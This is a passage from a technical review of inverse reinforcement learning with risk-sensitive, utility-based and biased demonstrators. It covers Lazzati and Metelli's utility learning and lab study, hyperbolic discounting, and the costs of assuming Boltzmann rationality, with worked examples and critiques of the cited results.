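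Their simpler algorithm counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state with each running total, and chooses actions in the same proportions. In 50 small random problems, its average distance from the demonstrator fell from 0.081 with 20 demonstrations to 0.005 with 10,000. Ordinary behaviour cloning, which ignores the total, started at 0.099 and never got below 0.068. When the demonstrators themselves ignored the total, ordinary cloning was slightly better because it had less to learn.

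A second algorithm also uses the transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution directly, then solves a linear program for the policy whose returns match that estimate most closely. The number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. In problems with 300 states, the counting algorithm barely improved between 20 and 10,000 demonstrations, staying about 0.17 from the demonstrator's return distribution. The second algorithm's estimate was within 0.024 of that distribution after 1,000 demonstrations. The researchers didn't run the linear program on these problems, but they show that its policy would be at most twice as far from the demonstrator's distribution as the estimate was.

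A copy reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes as well as their caution. Whatever their attitude to risk, the steady trader would do better by working every afternoon, unless they value rest and the rewards omit this. Matching returns provides no way to distinguish a mistake from a missing reward. It also gives no guidance in a new market, where the same distribution may be unattainable or unnecessarily poor. If the rewards are unknown, the copy has to match the returns under every possible reward function at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a moderate number of demonstrations contains enough information for this when the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm.

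### When the value of a visit depends on how often it happens

Some demonstrators care about how often they do something. Suppose someone eats lunch each day at one of two cafés and likes variety. If they go to the first on a share $d$ of days, their satisfaction is $\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{1-d}$, which is highest when they split their visits evenly. No fixed rewards for the cafés explain this preference. If one café has a higher reward, going there every day is best, and if the rewards are equal, every split is equally good.

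*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) studies demonstrators who maximise a concave function of how often they visit each state and take each action. The usual Bellman equations, which add an action's reward to the discounted value of what follows, fail here because they assume that a visit is worth the same however often it happens. IRL methods based on these equations can therefore exclude the true reward function. In the paper's example, a tired ship's captain prefers port A, worth 10, to port B, worth 5, but a steering error on the way to A could take the ship into shark-infested waters, worth −100. Because the captain knows they may make mistakes, they take a route to B that leaves more room for error. Standard IRL rules out the true rewards because a perfect navigator with those rewards would sail to A.

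Çelikok and colleagues instead turn the problem into a game, using an earlier theorem by Matthieu Geist and co-authors. In the café example, a large crowd replaces the person who wants variety. Each member chooses a café and enjoys it less the more people go there. The reward at a café with a share $d$ of the crowd is the slope of the satisfaction curve, $1/(2\sqrt{d})$. If 80% go to the first café, its reward is 0.56 and the other's is 1.12. The crowd averages 0.67, so someone who always went to the emptier café would get 0.45 more than average. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by switching, and it is also the best plan for the single person who wants variety.

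The feasible set now contains every reward function, including those that depend on the crowd, under which nobody could gain by departing from the observed behaviour. It includes the true one but is very large. An even split between the two cafés shows only that they are equally attractive at that split, not how quickly either would lose its appeal as it became more crowded, so the observer has to restrict the possible functions in advance. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities.

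The captain's case may not require a game. Çelikok and colleagues model the captain as maximising average reward minus a penalty for departing from low-effort habits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that ordinary reward functions are enough if the observer knows such a penalty and it is a convex function of the visit frequencies, and characterises all the rewards that fit. It also finds that standard maximum-entropy IRL recovers rewards up to potential shaping because of the particular penalty it uses, and that this can fail with other penalties. The game is more useful when the observer doesn't know what the demonstrator is trading against reward.

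Çelikok and colleagues list CVaR and variance penalties among the objectives that their framework covers. The framework can account for the spread of rewards at single steps, but not the spread of the return. The steady trader and the coin-tosser visit every state and take every action equally often, so any function of these frequencies gives them the same score. To explain why someone prefers steady days, an observer needs an objective that depends on the day's total.

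## Fifteen people and an accumulating payoff: learning a utility over total return

The simplest objective of this kind is the average of a utility of the total. If the utility is the square root, the steady trader scores 1 every day and the coin-tosser scores 0.85 on average. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use this as the decision model for IRL. They assume that the demonstrator picks the policy π that maximises

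$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,U(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H)\,\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and there is no discounting. The reward function represents the task, and the utility function $U$ represents the attitude to risk. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and $U$ rises continuously from $U(0) = 0$ to $U(H) = H$. A straight line gives an expected-value maximiser, a concave curve someone who avoids risk, and a convex curve someone who seeks it.

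### The same gamble with nothing and with 1,000 euros

Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone choosing between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the 50 euros if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros.

Suppose that the gamble pays off half the time and that the utility is the square root of the total.

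| Already earned | Utility of taking the 50 | Average utility of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.07 | 6.12 |
| 1,000 | 32.40 | 32.77 |

The best policy therefore depends on the past. A policy that looks only at the current state must treat both cases alike. If both are equally common, always taking the 50 gives an average utility of 19.74, always gambling gives 19.45, and the best policy gives 19.92. The loss from ignoring the past can be larger. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task, with utilities from 0 to 4, in which every policy that ignores the total averages 2.60 and the best policy averages 3.00. (They state the gap as 0.5, but their printed numbers give 0.40.)

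As with the Allais choices, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and doesn't track the money would mistake two deliberate choices for indifference.

### Adding the running total to the state

The remedy, which Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder published in 2014, is to add the total so far to the state. Every step then has zero reward except the last, whose reward is the utility of the final total. The next state and total depend only on the current state, the current total and the action, so this is an ordinary MDP and a planner can work backwards from the end. Reaching the choice with nothing has an expected utility of 7.07, and reaching it with 1,000 euros has an expected utility of 32.77. An earlier action with a 10% chance of earning the 1,000 euros and a 90% chance of earning nothing therefore has an expected utility of 0.1 × 32.77 + 0.9 × 7.07 = 9.64.

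Lazzati and Metelli again round the rewards to limit the number of possible totals. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that planning with whole distributions of returns can also maximise any expected utility if the task has a fixed length and no discounting.

Exponential utility, $U(G) = 1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, is a special case in which someone makes the same choice whether they have already earned nothing or 1,000 euros. Having earned $y$ multiplies the difference in expected utility between any two options by $e^{-\alpha y}$, which never changes which one is better. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that even here, discounting means the planner needs a different utility curve at each step.

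In ordinary IRL the observer doesn't know the rewards, so they can't compute the total and add it to the state. The state would have to include the entire history of states and actions instead, and the number of possible histories quickly becomes unmanageable.

### Why a reward for each step cannot replace the utility

In a single choice, the observer can include the curvature of the utility in the reward, but this doesn't work when payoffs accumulate. If the utility is the square root of total earnings, receiving 50 euros instead of nothing must add √50 − √0 = 7.07 to the reward when the demonstrator has earned nothing so far, but √1,050 − √1,000 = 0.78 when they have already earned 1,000 euros. A reward that depends only on the current step would have to add the same amount in both cases.

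Skalse and Abate's theorem from the discussion of the two routes extends this to infinite sequences with discounting. Their intuition is that there is always a policy that maximises the average of an ordinary return by looking only at the current state, whereas a risk-averse person may also need to know what they have already earned.

They also point out that a reward function can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. An observer can therefore always find a reward function that explains a cautious demonstrator who ignores the total. But that reward function may rank the policies the demonstrator rejected in the wrong order, which matters when an assistant can't find or carry out the best policy.

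*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) derives the form of the utility from axioms about preferences over sequences. If preferences are memoryless, each step adds a reward and multiplies all later rewards by a factor. Exponential utility has this form, since

$$1 - e^{-\alpha(x+y)} = (1 - e^{-\alpha x}) + e^{-\alpha x}\,(1 - e^{-\alpha y}).$$

Ordinary summed rewards require a further axiom, additivity, which removes the factor. The person who gambles only after earning 1,000 euros already violates memorylessness.

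An observer can still look for the step-by-step reward that best approximates the utility. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) developed an efficient algorithm for this and bounded the loss from acting on the approximation. In the example with 50 euros, the best policy based on such a reward takes the 50 every time and loses 0.18 in average utility.

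### Which utilities fit the same behaviour

Lazzati and Metelli treat the reward function as known and ask which utilities make the observed policy $\pi^E$ optimal. Writing $J^\pi(U)$ for the average utility of a policy, they define the feasible set as

$$\big\{\,U : J^{\pi^E}(U) = \max_\pi J^\pi(U)\,\big\}.$$

If nothing in the environment is random, this set contains every utility that rises with total return, because the sequence with the highest return maximises all of them. So demonstrations reveal something about the utility only when the demonstrator faces risk.

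Even then, the demonstrations may not narrow down the utility much. Suppose the observer knows that the utility has the form $G^c$ for some positive $c$. If the person takes the 50 euros when they have nothing, $50^c$ is at least half of $150^c$, so $c$ is at most 0.63. If they gamble when they already have 1,000 euros, that rules out none of these values. The square root ($c = 0.5$) and the tenth root ($c = 0.1$) fit the demonstrations equally well. But if the gamble had an 80% chance of paying off, a person with nothing should gamble under the square root and take the 50 euros under the tenth root.

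Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities from the same feasible set can have no optimal policy in common after either the transition probabilities or the rewards change. In their example with changed rewards, the demonstrator first prefers an even chance of 0 or 1 to a 90% chance of 0.5 and a 10% chance of 1.5. Under two utilities that explain this preference, a return of 0.5 is worth 0.1 and a return of 1.5 is worth 1.5, but a return of 1 is worth 0.9 under one and 0.8 under the other. After the change, the first action leads to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which is worth 0.80 under both utilities. The second action has a 90% chance of a return of 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its value is 0.81 under one utility and 0.72 under the other.

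The wrong choice does little harm there, but it can do a lot even in the original environment. Suppose a demonstrator takes a certain 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One utility in the feasible set values both options at 0.1. Another values the certain 0.5 at 1.099 and the gamble at 0.099. An imitator that relied on the first utility could take the gamble and lose nothing by that measure, but it would lose 1 by the second utility, whose scale runs only to 2. Copying the demonstrator's actions directly would avoid this, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge, but would not help in a new environment.

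### Identifying the utility from many environments

Observing behaviour in more environments narrows the feasible set, because the same utility has to explain the behaviour in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility is unique if the observer sees every deterministic optimal policy for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards. Their proof requires at least three states, two actions and two steps.

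Their proof builds gambles out of policies. In each environment, one action leads to a certain return and another to a higher or lower one, and the observer varies the probability of the higher return until both actions are optimal. This is the method that health economists use to measure how bad an illness is. With two steps and a true utility of $\sqrt{2G}$, the demonstrator is indifferent in three cases:

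- between a certain 1.5 and a 54% chance of 2, with 1 otherwise;
- between a certain 1 and a 57% chance of 1.5, with 0.5 otherwise;
- between a certain 0.5 and a 71% chance of 1, with 0 otherwise.

These give three equations for $U(0.5)$, $U(1)$ and $U(1.5)$, and their solution has $U(1) = 1.41$. One further gamble then determines the utility of any other return. The observer can't offer a gamble between 0 and 2, because both outcomes would include the same first-step reward, and a single later step can add at most 1.

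The theorem shows that enough variety can identify the utility, but no real observer can satisfy its conditions, which include exact points of indifference and a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. Each choice also includes a certain option, and Bleichrodt and colleagues found expected utility least reliable for such choices. Rawat and Rust cite a less demanding result for ordinary IRL, a proof that demonstrations from environments with linearly independent transition matrices yield rewards that carry over to new environments, even when the demonstrations don't fully determine the reward function.

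### Testing a utility and finding one

Lazzati and Metelli's first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a proposed utility. For each environment, it calculates how much average utility the demonstrator would be giving up if that utility were correct:

$$C(U) = \max_\pi J^\pi(U) - J^{\pi^E}(U).$$

The algorithm estimates the first term by sampling transitions and then planning in the expanded state. It estimates the second by averaging the utility over the returns in the demonstrations. It then adds up the differences and accepts the utility if the sum is below a chosen threshold. In the example with 50 euros, the best policy under a linear utility is to gamble every time, which yields an average of 575 euros. The demonstrator averages 562.50 euros, so $C$ is 12.50 under the linear utility, compared with zero under the square-root utility.

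The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility with a small total $C$. It stores the utility as a list of values at evenly spaced returns and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current utility and simulate the distribution of its returns.
2. Lower the utility of returns that this policy reaches more often than the demonstrator does, and raise the utility of returns that it reaches less often.
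3. Replace the result with the nearest list that never decreases, has the right values at both ends and is nowhere steeper than a limit $L$.

The algorithm returns the average of all the lists. In the example, if the algorithm starts from a straight-line utility, the best policy gambles with nothing accumulated and ends with 0 or 150 euros, whereas the demonstrator ends with 50. The second step therefore raises the utility of 50 and lowers that of 150, which bends the curve towards risk aversion. Because $C$ is a convex function of the utility, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum, as Ratliff and Mazumdar's method can.

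The table shows how much data is enough for an error of at most ε with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. $N$ is the number of environments, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

| Samples per environment | Testing one utility | Testing many, or searching |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | $N^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $N^4H^4L^2/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Transitions | $N^2SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $N^2S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ |

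Larger environments need more transition samples but no more demonstrations, because the algorithms use the demonstrations only to estimate a distribution of returns. However, the number of demonstrations required rises steeply as the allowed error ε shrinks. With one environment, five steps, $L = 10$ and an error of 0.1, the formulas give 2,500 demonstrations for testing one utility and 625 million for a search. These are worst-case guarantees, and a search may need far fewer in practice.

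The search also needs up to the order of $N^4H^4L^2/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. In simulations with up to 1,000 states and 20 environments, the number of rounds needed grew with the number of environments but not with the number of states or actions.

### The study

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a game with five steps and four levels. A player starts at the second level and has three actions:

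- Staying put pays 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros, depending on the level.
- Climbing pays nothing, but has a one in three chance of moving the player up a level.
- Cashing in pays twice as much as staying put, but has a one in five chance of moving the player down a level.

The participants knew all of these rules. They answered 33 questions, each giving a level, a step and an amount already earned, by saying what they would do. For example, they said what they would do at the third level on the fourth step if they had earned nothing, and if they had earned 1,000 euros. An expected-value maximiser climbs in both cases, because climbing yields an average of 467 euros over the last two steps, compared with 372 for cashing in. Someone whose utility is the tenth root of the total cashes in if they have earned nothing and climbs if they have earned 1,000 euros.

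Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the amount earned. No fixed reward for levels, steps and actions can explain such answers as deliberate choices by an expected-value maximiser, so this is evidence against the usual decision model. But it is weak evidence about people in general, because the participants were colleagues who understood MDPs. Even a random sample with the same result would give a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 88% for the share of people who answer this way.

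The answers were also hypothetical, and people may act differently with 1,000 euros they have earned than they say they would with an imaginary 1,000. Asking about the same situation with several different amounts may suggest to participants that the amount should matter. Careless answers can also look like dependence on past earnings, and repeating questions could have helped to rule out that explanation.

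Dependence on the past doesn't show that a participant maximises expected utility either. The seller with ten days to find a buyer took past offers into account but maximised a quantile. A participant who compares the total with a target would behave similarly.

Lazzati and Metelli also compared four utilities by how far, in per cent, each participant's policy fell short of the best possible average utility. They calculated one of the four separately for each participant, from that person's answers to eight single gambles.

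| Utility | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square of the total (seeks risk) | 45% |
| Straight line | 28% |
| Personal, from single gambles | 22% |
| Square root (avoids risk) | 13% |

They conclude that a square-root utility describes the participants better than a linear one. The measure doesn't support this, because a concave utility shrinks the same shortfall. A participant who stays at the second level and cashes in at the end is certain to earn 180 euros, while the best plan averages 797. The shortfall is 77% under the linear utility and 44% under the square root. Both utilities give the same answer to all 33 questions in this game, whatever the player has earned, so neither can predict the participants' answers better than the other. The square root also can't explain the ten participants whose answers varied.

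The personal utilities did better than the straight line for ten participants and worse for three. For one participant, the shortfall fell from 56% to 2%, and for another it rose from 58% to 76%. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude to single gambles over several steps, but the problem with the measure affects this comparison too. Counting how many of the 33 answers each utility predicts would be a fairer test.

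When the researchers ran their search on one participant's policy, the starting point affected the position of the resulting utility but had little effect on its shape, as one would expect when many utilities fit the policy. The search was fastest when it made very large changes, partly because the third step of each round undid most small ones.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* compares its model only with a risk-neutral model, not with any other method for inferring attitudes to risk. A lay summary of the paper nevertheless says that the model outperforms existing approaches in experiments.

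### When the reward is unknown too

All these results assume the observer knows the reward function. This is reasonable for a game with stated prizes, but not for most tasks where IRL is useful. An observer who doesn't know the reward doesn't know the running total either. Suppose earning the 1,000 euros takes effort that the person finds as bad as losing 900. The person then faces the second choice with a total of 100, and gambling there is evidence about the utility of totals between 100 and 250, not between 1,000 and 1,150.

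As with quantiles, an observer could first learn about the rewards from choices without risk, then introduce risk to learn the utility. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning both together to future work. In their later work on matching return distributions, they again mostly assume a known reward. Tung and colleagues addressed unknown rewards in 2026, but they used prospect theory and comparisons between a robot's actions, not a utility of the total return. No published method appears to learn such a utility together with an unrestricted reward function.

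## Simulated demonstrators with known biases: assuming, fitting or learning the decision model

Lazzati and Metelli could not check whether the utilities they fitted were right, because nobody knows what their 15 participants really wanted. Asking them would not settle it, because the biases that distort people's choices may also distort what they report (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). Researchers who program a demonstrator know its reward function and bias, so they can measure the error in an observer's inference.

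### Lunch with a weakness for donuts

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied demonstrators who discount the future inconsistently. Ordinary discounting multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, so the passing of time never changes which of two future rewards someone prefers. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $d$ steps away counts for only

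$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its value. With $k = 1$ per day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind.

The paper's main example is a walk to lunch, here with made-up numbers. A vegetarian café six steps away is worth 25 to Alice. A donut shop worth 10 is on the way, four steps from the start, and another branch of the same chain is three steps away in a different direction. With $k = 1$, the café counts as 25/7 ≈ 3.6 at the start and the nearer branch as 10/4 = 2.5, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count as 10 and the café, now two steps away, as 8.3, so she goes in. No preference would lead a good planner to take this walk, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone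 to the nearer branch.

Alice is naive, so she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in, so she takes an eight-step detour around the shop to reach a café that is worth 25/9, or about 2.8, to her. Economists have modelled this kind of planning as a game between a person's present and future selves, according to *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024).

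If the observer knows that Alice is naive, that $k$ is 1 and that donuts are worth 10, they can infer from her walk that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 to her. She would have gone to the nearer branch if it were worth less, and walked past the donuts if it were worth more. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality has to attribute the walk to noise.

Evans and colleagues don't give their observer these facts, so it uses Bayes' theorem to infer the rewards, the demonstrator's beliefs, the type and strength of discounting, and the amount of noise together. Often several explanations remain plausible. For example, Beth's detour also leads past a closed noodle shop, so she may have been avoiding temptation, or wanted noodles and not known that the shop was shut.

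In a test with three walks, the demonstrator ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The method gave a 59% probability that the demonstrator preferred the café, whereas under a model without inconsistent discounting, the inferred preference was for donuts. Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge, and 27 of them (54%) chose the café. They see the agreement as support, but 27 out of 50 is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The 95% margin of 7 points given in the paper is about one standard error for 50 people, and the 95% margin is about 14 points. Human judgement is also a weak test of the method, since people could make the same mistakes.

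### Changing one part of the planning equation

Chan and colleagues had a better yardstick, because they drew the true rewards themselves. A rational planner in their simulations finds the value of each state from the equation

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

They produced eight biases by changing one part of it at a time.

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
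|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control (likely outcomes seem more or less certain than they are); optimism or pessimism (good or bad outcomes seem more likely) |
| Rewards | "Prospect bias": gains and losses flatten out, and losses get a different weight |
| Sum of present and future rewards | Extremal bias: the best single moment counts, not the total |
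| Discounting | Two kinds of myopia (a lower γ, or a plan of only a few steps); hyperbolic discounting |

The prospect bias replaces a gain $r$ with $\log(1+r)$ and a loss with $-c\log(1+|r|)$. It has no probability weighting, its reference point is always 0, and it applies to each step separately. Chan and colleagues note that such a demonstrator maximises the expected value of a different reward function.

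The main experiment used 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer was given the demonstrator's exact bias and calculated the probability of every candidate. Chan and colleagues measured the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward function. The log loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and 4.16 if all 64 candidates are equally probable.

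A biased demonstrator can be easier to learn from than a rational one, contrary to what one would expect. After 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases gave a lower loss than perfect rationality when the researchers chose the best strength for each bias, though many other strengths made inference harder. Optimism gave the lowest loss. The prospect bias was the only one that never gave a lower loss than rationality, possibly because a demonstrator with this bias still maximises expected value, so there is no reason to expect its behaviour to vary more with the rewards than a rational demonstrator's does.

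### Why a biased demonstrator can reveal more

Suppose a walker can reach one spot in three steps and another, worth 4, in eight. The observer thinks the nearer spot is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. A rational walker goes to the farther spot in both cases, so the walk doesn't reveal the nearer spot's value. A myopic walker who looks only five steps ahead never considers the farther spot. They go to the nearer one if it is worth 1 and avoid it if it is worth −1, so a single walk shows the observer which value is correct.

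The general quantity is the mutual information between the reward function θ and the policy π,

$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example, the observer starts with an uncertainty of ln 2 = 0.693. The myopic walker removes all of it and the rational walker none. A rational demonstrator chooses the policy that earns the most, and if the same policy earns the most under many reward functions, it can't tell them apart.

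Chan and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated car that had to merge between two slower ones. Its reward function gave one of four possible weights to keeping up speed. When the car planned seven steps ahead, it merged in the same way whatever the weight, and the observer gained 0.004 nats of information about the weight, out of a possible 1.386. The gain was 0.562 with a horizon of five steps and 0.696 with three. These last two gains are close to what a single yes-or-no fact about the weight would reveal. If the car behaves differently for one of the four weights, the gain is 0.562, and if it behaves one way for two weights and another way for the other two, the gain is 0.693.

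A short-sighted car with a high weight on speed behaved differently, overtaking by driving off the road. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which would be a bad idea here.

They also prove that an observer can learn a reward fully from choices with Boltzmann noise even when rational choices would reveal nothing about it, because, as with the commuter, the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one action is. The proof assumes that the observer knows this frequency exactly. If one action is worth either 1 or 2 and the other is worth 0, a single choice with β = 1 provides less than 3% of the information needed to tell the two values apart.

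Observing behaviour under a second discount factor can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if a demonstrator's policy includes a known kind of randomness, behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. For the commuter with the old bicycle, potential shaping left the choices unchanged only at a discount factor of 0.5. A commuter with the same noise who cared only about today would ride on 88% of working mornings under the original rewards and 83% under the shaped ones, so their behaviour would help distinguish the two reward functions.

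### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

All these benefits require the observer to know the bias. Suppose instead that the nearer spot is worth either 1 or 5. The myopic walker goes there in both cases, so an observer with the right model learns nothing and its log loss stays at 0.69. An observer who assumes that the walker sees both spots and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 becomes 94% sure that the nearer spot is worth 5. That conclusion is wrong half the time, so the observer's average log loss rises to 1.43, which is worse than if it had not watched the walker.

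Chan and colleagues found the same in experiments with random MDPs and a driving task. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator worsened reward inference by far more than the results varied between correctly modelled biases, and could leave the observer with a worse estimate of the reward than before seeing the behaviour. But a rough model of the bias often avoided much of this harm. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did one who mistook a low discount factor for a short planning horizon, or the reverse.

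### Fitting the noise instead of the bias

Treating every bias as noise would be convenient, because an observer would only have to estimate how much noise there is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this approach on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where reward depends on colour. They first gave the demonstrator known reward functions and fitted β to its behaviour. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward function, and compared the result with those from a default of β = 1 and from an oracle that knew the true bias.

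When the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, the fitted method did about as well as the oracle. The default did much worse with very noisy demonstrators, but almost as well as the oracle when it assumed too much noise. If someone picks an option worth 1 less than the best one, the probability of this choice under the true reward function is at most 37% with β = 1 and at most 0.005% with β = 10. An observer who assumes too little noise, by setting β too high, therefore rejects the true reward function after the demonstrator makes a few mistakes, while one who sets β too low only learns more slowly.

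Fitting β also reduced the error for demonstrators with myopia or extremal bias, though often not to the oracle's level. For a demonstrator with both biases, the regret was 0.37 by default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. A regret of 0 means planning with the recovered reward works as well as planning with the true one, and 1 means it works no better than acting at random. The error margins are wide, about 0.1 each.

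Noise can partly stand in for myopia because both make differences between actions matter less. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 treats a difference of 4 that lies three steps ahead as a difference of 0.5. They take the better path 62% of the time, like a patient person with β = 1/8. For a difference one step ahead, the matching β is 1/2, so no single β fits both delays.

Fitting β did not help with optimism, however. Take an optimist who multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{0.5 \times \text{value}}$ and rescales. A 10% chance of 10 then seems like a 94% chance, so the optimist prefers it to a sure 2, although it is worth only 1 on average. No positive β makes someone choose the worse option more than half the time, so the best fit is β = 0. If the sure amount is 0.5, the gamble is better, the optimist almost never turns it down, and the best fit is about 18. A β fitted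 on one task therefore cannot be relied on in another. Ghosal and colleagues found that the fitted β varied much more between reward functions for optimism than for myopia, and that for extreme optimism a Boltzmann model did not fit the behaviour well under any reward function.

A good fit to behaviour does not guarantee accurate rewards either. With a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model matched the myopic behaviour closely, but the recovered rewards were still worse than the oracle's. Almost every candidate reward function matched the behaviour equally well.

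Asking people to compare completed routes may work better than changing β. Someone who misjudges probabilities plans badly but can still say which of two completed routes was better, because the outcomes are already known. In a study of seven people using deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for route comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

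### Learning how the demonstrator plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the decision model from data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't determine both the model and the reward, so some assumptions were still needed. Shah and colleagues always assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. They added one of two further assumptions, each with its own procedure.

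If the observer knows the reward functions in some tasks, it can learn the demonstrator's bias from those tasks. It trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from the map and the rewards. It then freezes the network and, in each new task, adjusts its estimate of the rewards until the network's predictions match the observed policy.

If the observer knows no rewards but can assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal, it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners. The network then produces a first guess at the real demonstrator's rewards, and further training adjusts the network and the rewards together. The starting point is essential because behaviour alone cannot distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its negative.

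The network was a value iteration network, which repeats an approximate version of the planning equation ten times and can learn the equation's details. The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The demonstrators were of six kinds, each with and without Boltzmann noise: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident (likely outcomes seem even likelier) and underconfident. Both procedures used 8,000 policies from the demonstrator, and the one with known rewards used 7,000 of them to train the network. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner earns when it plans with the recovered reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

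| Demonstrators | Network trained on optimal planners | Network trained on Boltzmann planners | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Six with noise | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| All twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Over all twelve demonstrators, learning beats both fixed assumptions. But an observer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and picked the matching assumption, would average 85.7%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from detecting noise rather than from learning a bias. The clearest exception is the noisy naive and sophisticated demonstrators, for whom the procedure with known rewards scored almost 99%, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

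Many errors in the inferred reward also have little effect on the score. In these grids, an agent that finds the best square and stays there does nearly as well as possible, even if it is wrong about all the others. Most biased demonstrators without noise eventually reach that square, so assuming that they are optimal lowers the score only slightly.

### Why the gains were modest

Shah and colleagues blame the network's imprecise planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimality, the score for the optimal demonstrator was 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the procedure with known rewards. The exact planner averaged 95.8% over the six demonstrators without noise, although five of them were biased. Without noise, then, a precise but slightly wrong model did better than a flexible but imprecise one, but with noise the exact planner scored only 48%.

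Another result in the paper's appendix shows that a decision model can predict actions well and still recover poor rewards. Shah and colleagues trained the network and the rewards together from a random start, without simulated optimal planners. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72% of actions correctly on new maps with the same rewards, more than any other method, but its recovered rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of actions correctly, partly because several actions are often equally good, but its recovered rewards earned 98% of the maximum.

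Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, left out the planner. They trained a network on pairs of policies and rewards to infer rewards directly from a policy. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, with 5,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for choosing the best version of the network, it came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator. The policies therefore contained the information needed to infer the rewards, and some of it had been lost by learning a planner and then working backwards through it.

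The method works even when the demonstrator doesn't attempt the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where it wanted an object, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

This takes a lot of labelled data. The robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In a harder version, where the arm circled the wrong position, average progress fell from 78% to 2% when the data was reduced to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. A simulator can supply the labels, but for a human demonstrator, someone would have to know the person's true rewards in hundreds of situations. The new behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training data.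 Someone who becomes more patient, or learns the task while demonstrating it, would break this condition. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who are still improving, and proves that some methods can recover their rewards but that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

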